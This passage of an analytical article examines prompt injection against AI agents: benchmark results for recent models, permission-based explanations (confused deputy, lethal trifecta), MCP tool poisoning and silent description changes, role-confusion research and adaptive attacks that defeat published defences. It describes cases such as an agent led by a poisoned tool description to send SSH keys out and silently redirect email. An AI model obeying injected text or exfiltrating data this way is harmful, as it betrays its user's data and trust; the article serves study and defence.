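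The results for Claude Opus 5 are less encouraging because they varied widely with the attacker. When Anthropic released it in July 2026, the company reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, the older coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts with reasoning switched on, and the newer one in 90.93%, both without the scanner. The model was the same in both tests, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

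Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

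The evidence for Google's current generation comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor that tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon resists the better-known attacks well, but PromptArmor has a commercial reason to stress how hard its own test is.

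### Whether the laboratories expect a complete fix

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised a complete solution to prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem would probably never be fully solved. Even after its later results, it plans to use GPT-Red alongside human testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring rather than rely on training alone. It also reports that scaling up the training has kept revealing new attacks that break existing models.

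Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser against an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the defence it faces. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. In its post on the results, Anthropic called even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune.

Anthropic's products reflect this caution. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, always runs the scanner, so the unprotected version in the browser test isn't available as a product. Without the safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Adding the scanner and the check on tool calls, both of which are software around the model, reduced that number to zero.

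## The view that the fault lies in the permissions and trust around the model

A third explanation puts the fault in how the model is connected to other systems. A model that follows an injected instruction just writes text, and that text causes harm only if someone has connected the model to an inbox, a bank or another system that acts on it. On this view, the people who set up those connections gave the agent real powers and let text from strangers control how it used them.

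Suppose a payment reference leads the budgeting assistant to try to transfer £500 to a stranger. If the bank offers only a tool that lists transactions, the assistant can't make the transfer. The same mistake by the model transfers the money if the bank also offers a transfer tool and the application doesn't ask for approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, says that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. David C of the UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, blames the model's design, so the two explanations are compatible.

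In one of the agencies' invented examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data might do the same, because the request came from its user. The company's mistake was to let the agent do things for the employee that the employee was not authorised to do.

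### The original confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from a real case, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes with a few details changed. It happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory so it could store usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

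Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler could have checked for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files too, and some people might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Each new rule for opening files made some secure program insecure or stopped a legitimate one from working. The last version of the rules Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

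Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. He proposed using a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file. They would have none for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one on, and the compiler wouldn't have to determine anyone's intentions.

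An agent with its user's credentials has much the same weakness. In the £500 example, the payment reference determines where the money goes, and the user's login authorises the payment. The records may not show that someone other than the user directed it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the logs because they were all carried out by a trusted agent.

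A capability for the budgeting assistant might let it read March's transactions from one account and do nothing else. An injected request for a transfer would then fail even if the model tried to carry it out. But someone has to work out what each task needs before the agent starts. That was easy for Tymshare's customers, who named a single file, but it is much harder for a user who asks an agent to sort out their finances. Several research designs try to restrict agents' powers in this way.

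### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) offers a simpler rule for which combinations of powers are dangerous. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow them and send the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not other harms.

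| Missing element | What an injection can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Steal anything confidential | The agent may delete or publish things, mislead its user, or exchange messages with an attacker's server |
| Untrusted content | Reach the model | A malicious tool's own code may steal data, and the agent may make honest mistakes |
| Outside communication | Send data out, or fetch new instructions from an attacker's server | The agent may change or delete the user's files, or mislead its user |

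Untrusted content is the hardest of the three to remove, since a tool description from an outside developer counts too. Willison points out that outside communication includes loading an image from a website or giving the user a link to click, because an agent can pass on data either way.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An earlier post, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025), describes the danger of combining untrusted content with tools that can act on the user's behalf. An agent that can delete files but can't reach the internet has this combination but not the trifecta. Untrusted content alone can make an agent give a misleading answer.

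Past attacks support the idea that permissions matter. Willison lists 17 cases in which researchers reported data theft through AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He says the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. The thefts stopped even though the models were presumably as easy to fool as before. But a company can close only the routes it knows about. When Microsoft patched an injection flaw in Copilot Studio in 2026, an opinion piece in SC Media argued that the patch had closed one path and left Hardy's problem unsolved.

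People who connect tools themselves have no company to do this for them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. For example, a tool that searches email may be harmless in one session but dangerous in another that also includes a tool for posting to websites.

Sometimes a single server supplies all three elements. The server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, could read public comments written by anyone, open private projects and publish text. The NSA blames the blanket access to both private and public projects that users gave the server.

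Agents are also gaining more power to act. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 publicly available tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, rather than only reading or calculating, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

### Descriptions that change after approval

An application's designers also decide whose text can direct these powers. According to the March post, most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it, and make no further distinctions. A tool description from an unknown developer may then enter the model's context with the same authority as one from the user's employer.

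Users often approve tools without seeing all the text the model reads. In April 2025, Willison noted that applications didn't normally show users the full tool descriptions. Some showed them at first but didn't warn users if a description changed later.

Security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a rug pull. The protocol's change notification gives little protection, because it doesn't specify what changed and a malicious server could fail to send it.

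*ChainWatch* (2026) points out that clients have no built-in way to detect a changed definition, and that the protocol doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes rug pulls to the lack of any cryptographic check on definitions. Without one, a client can't confirm that the description the model reads is still the one the user approved.

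The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an application to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose description was harmless at installation. The description changed after the malicious server's second use, and the application exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without asking.

A client could prevent silent changes to a tool's description by saving the approved text and asking the user to approve any new version. Willison recommended something similar in 2025. This safeguard wouldn't require a better model, so silent changes are probably the clearest example of a fault outside the model. Users would still have to judge the new text, and the safeguard wouldn't detect a change in the tool's code.

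Poisoned tool descriptions seem to have been rare in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) scanned thousands of entries in four public registries and found suspicious tool text in 18 servers. At least one was a deliberately vulnerable teaching example, and the developers of five apparently didn't realise that naming other tools in a description could confuse a model. But a scan would miss any descriptions that became malicious afterwards.

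### A poisoned tool in Copilot Studio

Microsoft examined the consequences of such a change in a 2026 analysis of Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents. In its scenario, a finance team's agent helps analysts with invoices. It can read the company's supplier records, use Outlook email and call an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. A manager on the team approved the server, but nobody did a separate security review.

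The server's developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary shown to users. The change takes effect immediately if the company's settings don't require fresh approval. The next time an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent also collects a summary of thirty unpaid invoices and sends it to the outside server. The server returns a believable result, and the analyst sees an ordinary answer.

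The agent had permission for all of these actions. It read the invoices using the analyst's access, and the company had already approved the server that received them. Microsoft says the default settings might not raise an alert. It locates the weakness in the trust between the systems, and advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as a changed system prompt.

Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. The company names no victim and gives no success rate, so the scenario is better evidence of how permissions can combine than of how often a model would follow such a description. Microsoft also recommends several of its own security products as the solution.

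The company's permissions were also broader than the job required. The agent needed to send one supplier's bank details to the server, but the company had approved the server as a destination without limiting what the agent could send there.

### Tools offered by websites

MCP users choose which servers to install, but WebMCP, an experimental feature of Google's Chrome browser, lets websites offer tools to an agent as it browses. On 9 June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) warned people building such agents that these tools could carry injected instructions in two ways. A malicious website could put the instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs, and an honest website's tool could return them in content such as a user's comment.

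These agents can work in browser sessions where the user is already logged in, so an injected instruction might let an attacker use the user's accounts without a password. Chrome's developers say nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. They recommend restricting the agent to websites relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm actions.

They also advise agents to assume that a tool can change things unless its description or a "read-only" label clearly indicates otherwise. This exception seems too generous, because both come from the website.

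In separate advice updated in September, Chrome for Developers asks websites to label tools that return other people's content and tools that take serious actions, such as transferring money. These labels should help agents deal with honest websites. WebMCP was still on trial in October, and Chrome for Developers described it as subject to change.

### Theft without a confused model

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a malicious MCP server that stole email without misleading a model. Someone had published it under the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, said it had nothing to do with the package. The first fifteen versions worked properly, but the sixteenth added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

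An agent using the server wrote an ordinary email to the right person and called the right tool. The server's code then added the extra recipient, which the model never saw. The users' mistake was trusting the package with their email. A new architecture or better training would not have helped, because even a model that ignored every injected instruction would have sent the emails.

Nobody knows how many people this affected. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the server and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and assuming that a fifth were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also warned that users may trust a tool for months before it becomes malicious, but this one seems to have become malicious after only two days. Its author uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September,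 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).

The postmark-mcp theft resembles the one in Microsoft's scenario, since both sent private data to a tool's developer without the user's knowledge. But the line of code in postmark-mcp could copy only emails that passed through that server. The outside server in Microsoft's scenario had no direct access to the company's invoices and got them only because the agent fetched them. A misled model can therefore let a malicious tool use other tools' powers.

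### Whether permissions matter only because models can be steered

People who blame the model can reply that many office workers have the whole lethal trifecta, since they can open private files, read letters from strangers and send email. Employers don't usually regard this as a security flaw. A finance clerk who found a request for thirty unpaid invoices in the help text of a bank-details form would probably ask a colleague about it. On this view, the permissions in Microsoft's scenario were dangerous only because the agent, unlike the clerk, would follow the instructions in the text.

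Willison's posts support both sides. He tells users to avoid the trifecta, but says the underlying problem is that models follow any instructions that reach them, whoever wrote them. He also says the weaknesses aren't inherent to MCP.

Microsoft partly concedes the point when it recommends "least agency, not just least privilege". Its reasoning is that an agent with minimal permissions can still do harm if it has too much freedom in using them.

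A defender of the permissions view could answer that the company should have let the agent send the server only bank details. That would have blocked this theft, but the company would need a similar rule for every tool and every kind of data. Tymshare's fourteen "ands" and "ors" suggest that such rules tend to grow more complicated.

Both sides are right about part of the risk. For an injected action, the chance of harm on a given task is roughly

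P(harm) = P(injection arrives) × P(model follows it) × P(system allows the action)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The earlier estimate of one bad task in a million used only the first two factors, which amounts to setting the third to one. Training reduces the second factor but can't guarantee that it reaches zero. Removing the transfer tool from the budgeting assistant reduces the third factor to zero for transfers, and the attacker's skill then makes no difference.

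However, an application can do this only for actions its user doesn't need. An assistant that pays bills must be able to transfer money, so its safety again depends partly on the model. The third factor is always one for misleading answers, because every agent must be able to write to its user.

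## Whether a model can tell who wrote the text it reads

Suppose two of the payment references in the budgeting example contain requests, one to send the user's bank statement to an unknown address and the other to set a reminder to water the plants. A model might ignore the first because it looks like theft, but the second doesn't look like an attack. A model that could tell where the requests came from would ignore both, because the user made neither.

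*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes attack memorisation, in which a model recognises familiar signs of an attack, from role perception, in which it tracks the source of text. The difference matters most when an attack is new. Attack memorisation should fail once an attacker avoids the familiar signs, whereas role perception should protect the model however the attacker words the request.

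According to both the design view and the training view, training has made models harder to fool. The training view is that models can learn to track sources, while the design view is that they will only ever learn the signs that usually go with a source, which attackers can copy.

### A simple rule that models could learn

A model has enough information in its context to find the role label on any message, because no text from a user or a website can produce the special token that opens the label. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the model only has to look back to the last special token and read the role name beside it. They argue that a two-layer transformer could do this.

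This is a problem for the strongest form of the design argument. A transformer's design doesn't prevent it from identifying the source of a message, though it doesn't force the model to treat the message according to its source.

Ordinary training may not teach this rule, because other rules work just as well on ordinary conversations. User messages usually sound like a person asking for something, and tool results usually look like data, so a model that guessed the source from the style would nearly always be right during training. It would be wrong only when a tool result sounded like a user, which is how attackers write their injected instructions.

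A model that followed the rule perfectly could still identify only a text's role label, not who wrote it. It would give a poisoned tool description in the developer message the developer's authority, so recognising roles better would help mainly against instructions injected through tool results.

### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues looked for information inside the model about the source of the text it reads. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, h, that represents what it has read so far. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to estimate from h the probability that the token belongs to each of five roles, written P(role | h). The roles are the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answers, and tool output.

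Such a probe would be hard to interpret if it were trained on real conversations. User labels and user-sounding text nearly always occur together there, so nobody could tell which of them the probe had learned to detect. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and put every passage under each of the five labels. The words in the five copies are identical, so the probe can distinguish them only by the label's effect on the model's internal state. The researchers also added filler text where necessary so that the probe couldn't rely on a passage's position.

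Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The probes had learned only from labels, yet they responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and they call the resulting mistakes role confusion.

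The researchers then relabelled 200 conversations as tool output, which roughly matches an indirect injection. The table shows how the probes scored the text that users had written. "Userness" is the probability that a token belongs to the user, and "Toolness" is the probability that it belongs to a tool.

| Model | Userness with the correct user label | Userness with a tool label | Toolness with a tool label |
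|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by at most 12 percentage points in the third column. It would have fallen to nearly zero if the models had followed the labels.

All four models are open, because a probe needs access to a model's internal state. They have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The probes are linear, so they add up the numbers in h with fixed weights. A model might store the correct label in a form that such a probe can't read.

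### From 2% to 70%

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion affects what agents do. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. The instruction was always the same, but the researchers presented it in 212 different ways, which changed how much it resembled a user's message to the model. They made 1,000 attempts and measured the instruction's Userness in each one before the model replied.

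The attack's success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role each presentation claimed, a necessary control because presentations that openly attributed the instruction to the user may simply have been better attacks. The coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601).

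Ye and colleagues also built an attack intended to work only if a model misidentifies the role that a piece of text comes from. It succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models, compared with at most 4% for standard attacks. Rewording the injected text while keeping its argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

### Whether role confusion causes the failures

These experiments show that presentation and style affect whether an attack succeeds, because the researchers changed them while keeping the instruction or argument the same. They don't fully show that role confusion is the reason, since a change of style might raise Userness and also make the text more persuasive in some other way. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of who wrote the text without changing the text itself.

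In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command in two settings. In one, the user wanted the command carried out, and in the other, the user wanted a summary of a note that contained it. A probe of the model's internal state could usually distinguish the two cases, even when quotation marks and other formatting gave no clue. It scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So these models represented whether a command was something to do or something to read, at least when the user's request made it clear.

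The researchers then suppressed this signal while the model was running. This cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26% in a controlled test, but left it close to the original 34.6% on more realistic attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks. Yu and colleagues found a different signal by comparing runs in which the agent followed an injected instruction with runs in which it did not. Suppressing that signal cut the AgentDojo rate to 21.2%. But in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed edit of this kind gave no protection against an attacker who adapted.

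The causal evidence is better for a related signal, which marks whether the user or the model wrote a message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a game in which the model's role depends on who wrote a message, though the model is never asked who wrote it. Editing the signal changed the model's role only in the direction the researchers predicted. Two of the models didn't separate the two sources even before the edit.

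In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on 2,000 injections for each of two open models. They scored each signal by the chance that it would rank an injected prompt above a harmless one. On Qwen3.6, a signal based on role confusion scored 0.82 for attacks that succeeded but only 0.63 for attacks that failed. PIShield, a detector trained to spot injected prompts, scored 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. The pattern was the same on the second model, Gemma 4, though the difference for role confusion was small.

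This is what one would expect if models resist attacks mostly by recognising them and give in mostly when they mistake the source. But it is only a correlation, and a signal based on where the model directs its attention predicted successful attacks better than role confusion did. Recognising an attack also doesn't always lead a model to resist it. In a study by Dong and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had flagged an injection.

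Role confusion probably contributes to many successful attacks, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause of prompt injection in general.

### Training against one kind of imitation

If a model learned to track sources, training it to resist one kind of imitation should help it resist others. Edelman and colleagues tested this. They distinguish text that imitates the style of a user's message from text that imitates the formatting around one. The second kind can't contain real special tokens, so a model that relied on those tokens to identify user messages would never mistake it for one.

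Researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B who had written various parts of a conversation, and misleading style and misleading formatting both fooled it completely. They then trained one copy of the model to resist misleading style and another to resist misleading formatting. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on formatting was no better at resisting misleading style. The copy trained on style improved slightly on some misleading formatting, to at most 36% accuracy, but did not improve on formatting that copied Qwen's own.

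The researchers also trained a much smaller model from scratch, and its behaviour suggests why. After ordinary training, it relied on style, and misleading formatting didn't fool it. When they trained it to resist misleading style, it began to rely on formatting, which was also an unreliable clue, and it still didn't learn to tell real special tokens from imitations.

Leading models also confuse roles when an injection combines both kinds of imitation. Edelman and colleagues measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the request was in a tool result, and divided this by how often it did so when the user made the same request:

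R = P(model acts | request in a tool result) / P(model acts | request from the user)

A model that always respected the source would score 0, and a model that ignored it would score 1. On one group of AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.63. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.04, so it was about as likely to obey the tool result as the user. The test let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, but some real tools would filter some of them out.

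These results are good evidence that current models haven't learned to track sources, but weaker evidence about what models could learn. Edelman and colleagues think future training may eliminate this particular attack, but warn that adding examples doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a reliable rule.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Most published defences did well in their first tests, but those tests usually used a fixed set of known attacks, and a defence can pass by blocking only those.

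In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who learned from each failed attempt and tried again, with large computing budgets. Some attackers were automated, and the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
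|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats trusted text, or adds a carefully chosen prompt | Over 95% against all three |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and every case tested against StruQ |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to screen text for attacks | Over 90% against three detectors, 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% against MELON when the attacker knew how it worked; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

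The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, which builds on SecAlign, allowed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to succeed. On a smaller set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because they tested each defence using its original test. Two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty of resources, so the results show that the defences can be broken but not how often criminals would make the effort.

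Ye and colleagues treat this study as evidence that defences rely on memorised attacks. That reading is reasonable, but a model that tracked sources imperfectly would also fail against a determined attacker. The details do fit role confusion, though, since most of the attacks that one automated attacker found against the trained models worked by passing as system-level text.

### What later tests found

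Later studies have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though not always such a large one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B. The average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some defences that did very well against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones.

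*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked the model's answers before users saw them, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This check doesn't need the model to know who wrote the text it reads, but it covers only the model's answers.

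*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can tell who wrote the text, because it made the attacker's goals harmless. In one of its 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the injected text tries to make the agent record some health readings. Recording them doesn't look like theft, so a model that only recognises dangerous requests has little reason to suspect the instruction.

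Each attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each scenario. Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the weaker attacker, and Gemini 4 Argon ran the stronger one. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, all attempts |
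|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon did well in the first column, but a stronger automated attacker still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues note that human testers also now rarely find successful attacks on recent Gemini models, and that attacks taken from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time. The researchers had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so Google's products may be safer than the model tested alone.

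The best evidence here for the training view is still that Argon resisted far more often than the other models, even though the requests were harmless. But it may have done so without tracking where the requests came from. A model could notice that a health record has nothing to do with a tutoring session and ignore the request for that reason, whoever made it. This would help, but it would give less protection when the attacker's request is related to the user's task.

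### Untrusted text in a mock tool call

If models gave tool results the least authority, developers could easily protect a model from untrusted text by presenting the text as the result of a tool call the model never made. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They expected it to work.

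Seven models acted as judges in three tasks: marking answers to maths problems, scoring answers out of ten, and choosing the better of two answers. The attacker wrote a worthless answer intended to win the judge's approval. Automated attackers put the same effort into each prompt layout, so that none had an unfair advantage.

The mock tool call made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, and its effect was unclear in the other 30. When GPT-5.4 marked maths answers, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with everything in a single user message and 60% with the answer in a mock tool result. Warning the model not to trust the answer cut the success rate to 2% in the single-message version, but the rate was still 63% with the mock tool result.

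Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to trust tools because tools are usually right. A calculator or search engine is often more reliable than the user, so a claim that an answer is correct may seem more believable in a tool result than in a user message. They argue that a role label has to convey both where text came from and how far to trust it.

This result counts against the strongest version of role confusion, in which models ignore labels and go entirely by style. If that were true, moving the answer into a tool result should have made little difference. It often made a large difference in the wrong direction, so the models seem to have detected the change but misinterpreted it. However, the mock tool call also changed the prompt's layout, which may explain part of the effect.

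The study has other limits. Most of the models answered without extended reasoning. When GPT-5.4 mini used it, the same attacks on mock tool results succeeded 27% of the time, down from 97%, although the attackers had no chance to adapt. The judges also had no tools to misuse, and believing a false claim isn't quite the same as obeying an instruction.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with system messages. Models received two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in plain text and to answer in a structured data format. Sometimes both were in the user's message, and sometimes one was in the system message. Moving an instruction to the system message made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, as it should, but made Llama 3.1 8B follow it 29 points less often. Because the move changed Llama's behaviour,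 Llama must have distinguished the system message from the user's message, but it did not give the system message priority.

The position of text in the context also affects how models treat it. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b treated almost any text at the start of the context as a system message, while a real system message placed 100 tokens later scored only 5% for the system role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, compared 14 open models and found that an opening system message lost most conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model. In gpt-oss models, it won most of the conflicts in which it had any effect. Models with the same basic design can therefore handle sources quite differently, which suggests that training has a large influence.

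### A test that could settle the dispute

A model can pass tests on known attacks by recognising the attacks, so more of these results won't settle whether models can learn to track where text comes from. A better test would compare two models trained on the same data, one with an ordinary design and one with a design that marks the source of the text, as in ASIDE. The training data would include some kinds of imitation and keep others only for testing.

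Researchers would then put harmless but relevant requests in tool results, so that neither model could reject them as dangerous or out of place. A strong attacker would adapt its attacks to each model, using the kinds of imitation left out of that model's training. The researchers would measure R, the ratio Edelman and colleagues used. They would also have to check that both models still followed legitimate instructions in tool results, such as the bank's request to fetch the next page of transactions.

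If R stayed near zero for the ordinary model, that model would have learned something general about sources, and the training view would be right. If R stayed near zero only for the model with built-in marks, that would be strong evidence that the ordinary design was at fault. If both models failed, neither better training nor this change of design would be enough. Even a good result wouldn't guarantee safety, since Nasr and colleagues point out that passing a test doesn't prove a defence is secure.

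Edelman and colleagues ran a small version of half of this test on Qwen, and the ordinary model failed. But they fine-tuned a model that was already trained, which may be too late to change how it identifies sources. The other half has not yet been run. They report that earlier studies found models with built-in role marks resisted prompt injection better, but that those studies didn't test the models against imitation formatting.

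## How an injected instruction leads to calls on other tools

An injected instruction can cause harm through a tool call only if it enters the context, it influences a call the model writes, the client executes that call, and the user does not stop it. Each of the three views explains some of these steps better than others.

### One payment through four links

Suppose the budgeting assistant can now pay bills as well as list transactions. Its user has also connected a currency converter from a developer they know nothing about, and the converter's description contains an instruction about payments. The user asks the assistant to pay a £60 electricity bill, which doesn't require currency conversion.

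The instruction is already in the context when the user makes a request, because the converter is connected. This first step supports the permissions view, because an application that loaded the converter only for conversions would have kept the instruction out of this task, whichever model it used.

The model then writes a call to the bank's payment tool, and the converter tool's description can influence every digit of the account number. Design explains why this is possible, but training better explains why some models resist such instructions far more often than others.

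Next, the client sends the call to the bank with the user's login, and the call doesn't record which text the model took the account number from. This link also supports the permissions view, as does the last link if the application asks for approval but shows only that the assistant wants to make a payment. The user asked for a payment, so they will probably approve it.

### Two experiments with Cursor

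The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which describes two experiments with Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI agent. In both, the researchers connected a malicious server whose only tool was described as adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions that the user wouldn't normally see.

In the first experiment, the user wanted the agent to add numbers. The agent also read private files on the user's computer, including SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and the kind of settings file that often holds credentials for other MCP servers. It sent their contents to the malicious server in its call to the addition tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but it showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view hid the stolen key.

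The second experiment added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The user asked the agent to email a particular person, but the agent used the trusted tool to send the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not need the addition tool to do this. The attacker's address appeared in the inputs to the email tool, but the agent did not otherwise mention the change.

These experiments show that such attacks were possible in April 2025, but Invariant Labs gives no success rate and doesn't name the model that Cursor was running. The company also had a commercial interest, since it recommends its own security software as part of the solution.

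### Why approving tools one at a time isn't enough

The second experiment matters because people usually assess tools one at a time. A careful user might have correctly concluded that the email tool came from a reputable company and that the addition tool could only add numbers. The harm came from the addition tool's description, which the model read alongside the email tool's.

A set of tools can therefore be dangerous even when each tool's code is harmless. To prevent the redirected email, the user would have had to disconnect the malicious server, so that its description never reached the model. Forbidding the agent to call the addition tool wouldn't have helped, because the agent redirected the email without calling that tool. Invariant Labs adds that if a server changes its description after approval, it can take control of an agent without appearing in the log that the user sees.

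One possible remedy is to reject any description that gives the model orders about other tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested a simple scanner that looked for suspicious wording in descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine named another tool for a good reason. The description of a file-opening tool, for example, might include an instruction to use a different tool for plain text. Developers want descriptions to influence how the model chooses between tools, so a scanner can't treat all such influence as an attack.

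### What an approval prompt can reveal

Requiring the user to approve each call, rather than each tool, could have stopped both thefts if the user had seen the full inputs. An unfamiliar email address would have stood out, and so would a long key in a request to add two numbers.

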